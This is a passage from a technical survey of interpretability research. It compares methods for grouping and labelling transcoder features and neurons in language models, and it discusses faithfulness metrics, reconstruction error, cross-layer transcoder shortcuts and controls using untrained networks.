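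GPT-5 mini can presumably link Dallas to Texas on its own, so it could have drawn some of the names from the prompt, even though its instructions were to take them only from the descriptions. The steering results are better evidence that the groups were real, because setting a group to zero made the correct answer less likely and doubling it made that answer more likely.

The method did much worse on addition. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude adds numbers by combining an exact calculation of the last digit with a rough estimate of the total. On about 200 addition prompts, GPT-5 mini produced 1,885 groups, but only 12 had names that described any step in the arithmetic. Most had names such as "plus sign" or names that mentioned particular digits.

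These groups still scored 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection in a sample of 20 graphs. Both tests measure whether the features in a group resemble each other, but similar features don't necessarily reveal how the model gets its answer. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their grouping ignores each feature's connections, layer and position in the prompt. Connections did help Ameisen and colleagues correct the label of an addition feature.

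The method also works poorly on neurons. On the capitals questions, it grouped 60.2% of transcoder features but only 21.6% of neurons, and for a question about Burlington it found a "Vermont" group among the features but not the neurons. The descriptions may be the cause, since ADAG found groups of neurons for individual states without relying on descriptions.

#### Searching many graphs

At this price, researchers can annotate graphs without knowing in advance which are interesting. Patel and colleagues did this for 1,000 prompts from Wikipedia. Another model, GPT-5.4, rated the annotated graphs, and people reviewed the ten highest-rated graphs and found two worth reporting.

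One of the two prompts describes a highway that "begins to follow the North", which the model continues with "Fork". Several groups are about rivers, although the prompt doesn't mention water. The model's longer continuation is "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning to name a river. The researchers did not test this by steering the groups.

Features can be grouped by similar texts without using written descriptions. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) represents each feature by the model's internal states on the tokens where the feature is most active, then groups features whose sets of states are close together. This avoids errors in the descriptions, but someone still has to name the groups.

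### Finding features by editing a fact

Another way to find related features is to change a fact and see which parts of the graph change. Friedman and Song (2026) do this in *Circuit-Diff* by editing the model's weights while keeping the prompt the same. In their main example, they make Gemma-2-2B complete a prompt about the Eiffel Tower's location with "Rome" instead of "Paris".

They use an existing editing method called MEMIT, which makes small changes to the MLPs in several layers. They then build an attribution graph for the model before and after the edit, with the same cross-layer transcoder both times. For each feature at each token, they calculate how far its activation moved:

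$$\delta = \frac{a_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{before}}}{\max(a_{\text{after}},\,a_{\text{before}})}$$

A feature whose activation falls from 4 to 3 has a $\delta$ of −0.25. If its activation falls to 0, $\delta$ is −1 and the feature has disappeared, which makes it a candidate for the old answer. A feature that was inactive before the edit and active afterwards has a $\delta$ of 1. It has appeared, so it is a candidate for the new answer.

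Friedman and Song rank the candidates by

$$|\delta| \times |I_{\text{after}} - I_{\text{before}}|$$

where $I_{\text{before}}$ is the feature's influence on "Paris" in the first graph, and $I_{\text{after}}$ is its influence on "Rome" in the second. Nearly all the candidates have a $\delta$ of 1 or −1, so in practice the ranking depends on the change in influence.

Without a further filter, the method selects far too many features. Across 500 edits, features that appeared made up 94.4% of the graph after the edit, and features that disappeared made up 27.2% of the graph before it. The researchers therefore measure how much activations change on prompts about facts they did not edit, and keep only features whose change exceeds the 99th percentile of those changes. This reduces the shares to 14.0% and 3.2%.

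#### From Paris to Rome

Friedman and Song let readers judge each feature from its top example and the tokens it promotes, instead of writing labels. Many of the results fit the edit well. The features that disappeared include one that fires on "in" after "Louvre Museum" and one that fires on the date of the French Revolution. The features that appeared include ones for Romulus and Remus, Roman emperors, and rival popes.

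The list helps a reader connect the feature for popes with this prompt, which its top-activating examples alone would not. The list doesn't show exactly what the feature does. The feature might help the model produce "Rome", or it might be active only because the model now associates the tower with the city.

The lists also contain features with less obvious connections. Ten of the 15 highest-ranked features that disappeared have a top example about France. The others include examples about Java, Philadelphia and Jerusalem, so some may respond to locations in general. The second-ranked feature among those that appeared was also near the top of the list for unrelated edits (12 out of 25). It is active in the layers that MEMIT changes, so it probably reflects the editing process rather than the fact.

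A more basic problem is that the transcoder was trained to imitate the original model. On edited prompts, the share of influence that passes through its features rather than error terms fell by about 0.3, while on prompts about other facts it hardly changed. The transcoder therefore fits worst where the method most depends on it, and some of the apparent changes may come from the poor fit. Training the transcoder further on the edited model recovered very little of the lost share.

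#### Steering the selected features

Friedman and Song tested the selected features by steering them in the unedited model. Steering single features had little effect, so they steered the top 5% as a group and compared the effect with that of steering an equal number of the graph's most influential features. They made this comparison for 24 edits, using the best steering strength for each group.

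Features that appeared raised the new answer's logit by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the most influential features. With the filter, the increases were 8.16 and 4.94. Features that disappeared lowered the old answer's logit by 42.4, compared with 41.3 for the most influential features, but with the filter they lowered it by only 24.8, compared with 35.3. As in the swaps between states, removing an answer was easier than producing a particular new one, and choosing features by their connection to the fact helped mainly with the latter.

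## What makes a label faithful, and whether context helps

Steering a group of features can show that the group affects an answer, but the group's label may still be wrong. A label such as "Texas" could be a claim about where a component fires, what made it fire, what it changes in the output, or what role it plays in one circuit. The label can be right about one of these and wrong about another.

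### Four claims and their tests

The simplest claim is about where the component fires. A researcher can test it without intervening on the network, by comparing the label with recorded activations on new text, as in detection scoring.

To test a claim about what made a component fire, the researcher has to change the suspected cause and leave everything else alone, for example by replacing one word or suppressing one earlier component. If the label is right, the activation should change.

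To test a claim about the output, the researcher steers the component in the original model and checks whether the output changes in the direction the label implies.

A component's role in a circuit includes both what causes its activation on a particular prompt and what that activation affects. If the label "carries Texas to Austin" is correct, suppressing the "Texas" features should lower both the component's activation and the logit for "Austin". The researcher then suppresses the same features again while holding the component at its normal activation. If the effect on "Austin" passes through the component, much of the drop in the "Austin" logit should disappear.

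These invented labels each pass one test and fail another:

| Claim | Invented label | Why it passes | What it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it fires | "is" in sentences about a US state | Nearly all the sentences that activate the component name a state | Cause: replacing the state with "France" changes nothing, but replacing "capital" switches the component off |
| What made it fire | The word "capital" | Replacing "capital" with "governor" switches the component off | Effect: steering makes "the" more likely, not the names of capitals |
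| What it changes | Say a capital | Steering produces capitals on many prompts | Role: the component is inactive on the Dallas prompt, so it plays no part there |
| Role in one circuit | Carries Texas to Austin | Holding the component fixed blocks the effect of "Texas" on "Austin" | Where it fires: in other text, it is active on the names of many states |

Only the last three claims are about causes and effects, so a label can do very well on detection and still be unfaithful.

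Researchers also use the word "faithfulness" for whole circuits. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, define it as

$$\frac{L(C) - L(\varnothing)}{L(M) - L(\varnothing)}$$

where $L$ is the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit alone, and $\varnothing$ is a baseline with the relevant information corrupted. A score of 1 means that the circuit recovers the whole preference. On the task of naming the recipient of an object, their best circuits for Gemma-2-2B scored 0.34 with 50 feature activations per prompt and 0.55 with 200. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) mentions an earlier study in which the circuits that researchers actually interpreted scored only 0.21.

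This score measures how much of the behaviour the circuit explains, whether or not its labels are accurate, so a circuit could score 1 with every label wrong.

### The argument for context

The case for using circuit context has three premises: a label should describe a component's causal role, top-activating examples don't reveal the component's causes or effects, and attribution estimates both. If all three hold, an explainer given attributions should write more faithful labels than one given only examples.

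The first premise follows from what many researchers want labels for. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. A label that only describes where a component fires does little to help predict what changing the component will do.

There is good support for a weaker version of the second premise, that strong firing is a poor guide to which features matter for an answer. Chen and colleagues kept equal numbers of features from a cross-layer transcoder, choosing them either by how strongly they fired or by attribution. They then measured how far the reduced model's output was from the original's, using KL divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions. With 200 feature activations per prompt on the recipient task, choosing by attribution instead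 of activation lowered the divergence from 1.18 to 0.52 for Gemma-2-2B and from 1.32 to 0.85 for Llama 3.2 1B.

That result is about choosing features, though. An explainer can often guess a feature's cause or effect from the surrounding text in its top examples, even though the examples don't measure either. In Llama, labels from top examples predicted the effects of residual-stream features about as well as labels from any other single source.

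The third premise is the most doubtful, because attribution estimates causes and effects in a simplified version of the model.

### Errors from the replacement model

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that a replacement model matches the original exactly on the prompt under study only because its error nodes add back whatever the transcoders miss. The match is therefore no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

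The errors are still large in recent transcoders. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained four kinds of cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. They measured the fraction of variance unexplained:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|y - \hat{y}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|y - \bar{y}\|^2}$$

Here $y$ is an MLP's real output, $\hat{y}$ is the transcoder's estimate and $\bar{y}$ is the average output. An error of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than always guessing the average. The best transcoder's error averaged 0.27 across layers, and about 0.4 in layers 15 to 19. Abstract features, for which examples alone are often least helpful, tend to be in the middle layers, where the estimates are worst.

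Zhuo and colleagues also built attribution graphs for 100 prompts. In the best transcoder's graphs, an average of 90% of the direct input to a node came from features or tokens, and the rest came from error nodes. The contribution from error nodes accumulates over several steps, so only 62% of the influence on the answer could be traced back to the prompt entirely through features. The other 38% started at error nodes, which contain no features to label.

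These scores measure how much of the graph consists of features, and they can improve even if the features don't become more accurate. The transcoder with the worst reconstruction had the second-highest share of influence through features. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which gave the influence more paths.

#### The same output by a different method

A transcoder can also reproduce an output perfectly but compute it by the wrong method. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares this to sorting algorithms, which can produce the same sorted list in different ways. The problem is more serious for transcoders than for sparse autoencoders because a transcoder replaces a computation.

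Olah gives a simple example in which a network takes the absolute value of each number in a list. Each output depends on one input, and a transcoder normally learns this. Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated list, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned an extra feature for that list, because this let it handle it with fewer active features.

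The label "the first three numbers are all 1" would fit both the feature's activations and its attributions. But it would suggest that the network recognises the three numbers together, when it processes each one separately. If someone lowered the first number, only the first output would change in the real network, whereas in the transcoder the extra feature would weaken and affect all three outputs.

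Jacobian matching, the training method that penalises differences in derivatives, removed the extra feature in this example. Olah presents the work as preliminary. He doesn't think a perfect match would be desirable in a real model, because superposition blurs the derivatives.

### Do cross-layer transcoders skip steps?

Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026) argue that cross-layer transcoders have a further problem, because the training objective rewards them for turning a computation with several steps into one with fewer (*Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*).

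To show this, they built a tiny network by hand so that they knew exactly how it worked. It has four inputs, each 1 or −1, and it checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The first layer has four neurons, such as $e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1)$, one for each way in which a pair can differ. A single neuron in the second layer combines their outputs:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

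If only one pair differs, the sum of the four outputs is 1 and $i$ is 0. If both pairs differ, the sum is 2 and $i$ is 1.

Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder and a set of ordinary transcoders on all 16 possible inputs. Both reproduced the network perfectly, but only the ordinary transcoders kept its two steps. The cross-layer transcoder used eight first-layer features as a lookup table and had no active features in the second layer. Four of the eight each activated on one combination of inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote that answer directly into the second layer.

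This transcoder's labels would leave out the second-layer neuron, which the real network needs to give the answer. An attribution graph of the transcoder would still look ideal, because no error node would have any influence.

The cause is how training penalizes a transcoder's features. Each active feature adds a penalty, but having it write to more layers adds little more. In a common version, the penalty depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all the feature's output vectors. A feature that writes equally to four layers then incurs only twice the penalty of one that writes to a single layer, whereas four separate features would incur four times as much.

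This kind of error mainly affects labels about a component's role. In the toy network, a label could correctly describe both the inputs that activate a feature and the answer that follows, but miss the step between them. Steering might not reveal that step either. If the researcher adds the feature's output vectors at every layer, the intervention writes the answer in directly and bypasses the neuron that normally computes it.

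#### Evidence from real models

Lange and colleagues found signs of the same problem in larger models. In GPT-2 small, their cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders had similar numbers throughout. On a few dozen prompts in Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the cross-layer transcoder's contributions to the top answer came from the first two layers, while those of ordinary transcoders came fairly evenly from all layers.

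The two kinds of transcoder can also suggest different explanations for the same answer. Gemma-2-2B completes a phrase from the MIT software licence, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", with "sell". The ordinary transcoders contain features for lists of present-tense verbs, which combine with features for words about selling. The cross-layer transcoder has no counterpart to the verb features, and its graph suggests that the model has memorised the phrase.

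The verb features seem to represent something real. They were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of verbs and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them made the model write "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on an invented licence.

Lange and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't conclusive. The toy network has only 16 inputs, and a lookup table may not be practical for a real model. They also can't rule out that Gemma memorised the licence and that the intermediate step is an artefact of the ordinary transcoders. In the abstract of the conference version, they call the evidence from real models preliminary.

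#### Replies

One commenter on the post asked for inputs on which the toy network and its transcoder give different answers, and cared about unfaithful circuits only if they led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The authors liked the proposed test but argued that faithfulness requires more, since two methods of multiplication can agree on every input and still be different methods. Both points matter for labels, because a label that describes the wrong method might never cause a wrong prediction about the output, but it would lead to wrong predictions about what happens when someone removes an intermediate step.

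Another commenter thought the licence example might just be one missed feature. The authors replied that their objective explains why such features are missed, and that they were working on more cases.

They proposed penalising a feature's output to each layer separately as a simple remedy. A third commenter tried this on Qwen 3 and saw little difference in how active features were spread across layers. The experiment was informal, but it suggests that the remedy may not be enough.

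The later results from Zhuo and colleagues only partly fit the argument. Their transcoder used more features in the early layers than the difficulty of those layers would suggest, and they say the likely reason is that writing to later layers carries little penalty. But it used the most features in layer 16, near the middle of the model, as did the version with Lange and colleagues' activation function. The extreme concentration in the first layer may therefore depend on the model or the training. Counting features can't show whether a transcoder skips steps, because a layer can have many features and still lack an important one.

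#### Using neurons instead

Neurons avoid some of these errors because they are part of the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested six transcoder sets for Gemma 3 and found that, in late layers, the transcoders' derivatives matched those of the real MLPs less closely than the derivatives of a small set of active neurons did. The difference was 0.1 to 0.2 in cosine similarity. ADAG leaves the model's forward pass unchanged, so its attributions have no reconstruction error, but they are still estimates because RelP simplifies the backward pass.

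### Scoring a label on its own evidence

ADAG's label scores are partly circular. The explainer writes a label from an attribution profile, and the score measures how well a simulator can recover the same profile from the label. A high score shows that the label conveys the profile, but the profile may be wrong.

Suppose a profile gives a neuron a contribution of +4 to "Austin", but removing the neuron from the original model makes "Austin" more likely. The label "promotes Austin" would score well even though it is false. Similarly, if a word matters only because it directs the model's attention, the profile leaves it out. The label probably leaves it out too, and its score doesn't fall as a result.

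Scoring labels on activations is similarly circular when the labels were written from top examples. But activations are measured, so a detection score can show where a component fires. Attributions are estimates of why the component fired or what followed, so a score on them can't establish a cause or an effect without evidence that the attributions are accurate.

Interventions provide that evidence. When Arora and colleagues removed groups of neurons from the original model, several results fitted the labels and others contradicted them. In one contradictory result, the group labelled "medication safety deflection" turned out to be necessary for harmful advice.

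### What an intervention can confirm

A successful intervention is more direct evidence for the choice of components than for the wording of their label. Birardi and Paulo replaced one state's capital with another's by having the computer amplify a list of features. Renaming the "Texas" group "group 7" would not have changed the list, so the result would have been the same.

The names mattered somewhat, because they determined which features counted as the city, the state and the capital. Shuffling the human groups among these fields reduced the successes to zero. That supports the distinction between fields, but it can't show whether "Texas", "cities in Texas" or "the American South" is the best name for a group. Testing the wording would require checking whether someone who saw only the label could predict the results of new interventions better than someone who saw a rival label.

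A failed intervention can be misleading too. Chen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders are highly robust to changes in single features, so removing one feature may have little effect even if its label is right. Some features also matter mainly in combination. The researchers define the synergy of two features as

$$\text{Syn}(b, c) = M(\{b, c\}) - M(\{b\}) - M(\{c\})$$

where $M$ measures how much of the model's normal performance a set of features restores. If each feature restores 0.1 alone and the two restore 0.5 together, the synergy is 0.3. Testing either one separately would miss most of its effect. When Chen and colleagues took synergy into account in choosing 50 feature activations for the recipient task, the divergence for Llama fell from 1.33 to 1.22. With 200, it made no difference.

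#### When the prompt changes

A label based on a small set of prompts may fail on others. In questions about state capitals, a component might respond only to "Texas" and promote only "Austin". In recipes, the same component might respond to barbecue and promote "smoked". The label "carries Texas to Austin" would be accurate for the questions about capitals but wouldn't help explain what the component does in recipes.

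Labels from top examples also have this problem. The neurons in BERT, for example, seemed to have a different meaning in each dataset. But a contextual label usually comes from a much narrower set of inputs, and fifty questions with the same wording can't show what else a component does.

A label that applies only in some contexts is acceptable if it states its scope, for example "in questions about US capitals, promotes the name of the capital". Without the scope, a short label looks like a general description. A fair test would check the label on new prompts of the same kind and use unrelated prompts to find where it stops working.

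### Labels for untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, showed that labels can score about as well on detection and fuzzing for an untrained network as for a trained one. This limitation affects most of the label scores in this field.

They used models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open models, and compared each trained model with three randomised versions. One had random weights throughout, with the same average and spread as the trained weights. Another was the same except that it kept the trained token embeddings. The third was the model just before training began. As a control, they also ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different input vector each time it appeared.

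For each version, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream and sampled 100 features from each one. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored the labels. In the largest model they tested, the fuzzing scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Detection gave similar results. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was wider in the smallest models.

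This is probably because many of the features respond to a single token. A random network still receives the same embedding each time "Dallas" appears, and its layers preserve some of that structure. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for "Dallas", and an explainer can label it correctly, even though the network has learned nothing about the city.

The researchers checked this by measuring how widely each feature's activations spread across tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and didn't increase in this way.

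#### Which tests this undermines

The labels for the random networks may have been correct. If a feature fires on "Dallas", the label "Dallas" accurately describes where it fires. But the result makes it harder to conclude from a high average score that the features represent something the model has learned, or that the labels describe its computation.

It affects fuzzing and detection most directly. The FADE scores for clarity, responsiveness and purity also depend only on where a component fires, so they probably need the same control. Heap and colleagues tested neither these scores nor interventions. A random network's predictions are meaningless, so a label that correctly predicts how steering changes a trained model's answers is much harder to dismiss.

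Circuit context doesn't automatically solve the problem. In a random network, the attribution for a "Dallas" feature would still point to the word "Dallas", and WeightLens might well find and validate the same token. An explainer could then write an accurate contextual label for a feature that does nothing useful. Anyone who claims that attributions reveal learned computation should also run the method on a random network.

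Heap and colleagues argue that average label scores can't show whether autoencoders have found learned features in trained models. They don't claim that autoencoders fail to find them.

### The comparisons so far

To find out whether context makes labels more faithful, an experiment would have to change only the evidence the explainer sees and then test the labels by intervening in the original model. The main comparisons meet these conditions to different degrees.

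| Comparison | Components | Evidence used | Rival | Test | Only the evidence varies | Intervention in the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | Sparse features and neurons | Top examples and affected tokens | Labels from top examples | Writing text that activates the component; matching labels to steered text | Nearly | Yes, in the second test |
| Golimblevskaia and colleagues, WeightLens | Transcoder features | Learned weights | Labels from top examples | FADE | No | Yes, for one score |
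| Golimblevskaia and colleagues, CircuitLens | Transcoder features | Tokens that contributed, tokens affected | Labels from top examples | FADE | No | Yes, for one score |
| The same, with and without outputs | Transcoder features | Tokens that contributed, tokens affected | Labels from contributing tokens only | FADE | Nearly | Yes, for one score |
| Arora and colleagues, ADAG | Groups of neurons | Attribution profiles | Human labels from the same profiles | Predicting the profiles | No | No |
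| Birardi and Paulo | Groups of transcoder features | Responses to probes | Human groups and control sets | Swapping answers | No | Yes |
| Patel and colleagues | Groups of transcoder features | Written descriptions | Human groups | Matching features and texts to groups | No | No |
| Dreyer and colleagues | Neurons in image models | Attributions, to sort the images | Groups based on activations | Visual similarity | Yes | No |

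Only two of these comparisons come close to meeting both conditions, and both concern information about outputs. Adding affected tokens to top examples improved the output scores for Gemma's autoencoder features, but adding them to CircuitLens made no real difference to its faithfulness scores. The two results may be compatible, because steering a single transcoder feature had so little effect that even a perfect label might have scored badly.

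The evidence on causes is weaker. CircuitLens's labels described the inputs better than labels from top examples did, but the method also used clustering and different instructions. Dreyer and colleagues isolated the benefit of attributions, but they measured how similar the images in each group looked and did not score any labels. Chen and colleagues used attribution only to choose which features to label. GPT-5.2 then wrote the labels from top examples, so the label scores can't show whether attributions would improve the wording.

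The direct test outlined for ADAG, labelling the same groups once from profiles and once from top examples, would be more decisive. Giving both labels the same length limit would make it fairer. The test could cover causes as well as effects if the judge also predicted what happens when someone replaces a word in the prompt.
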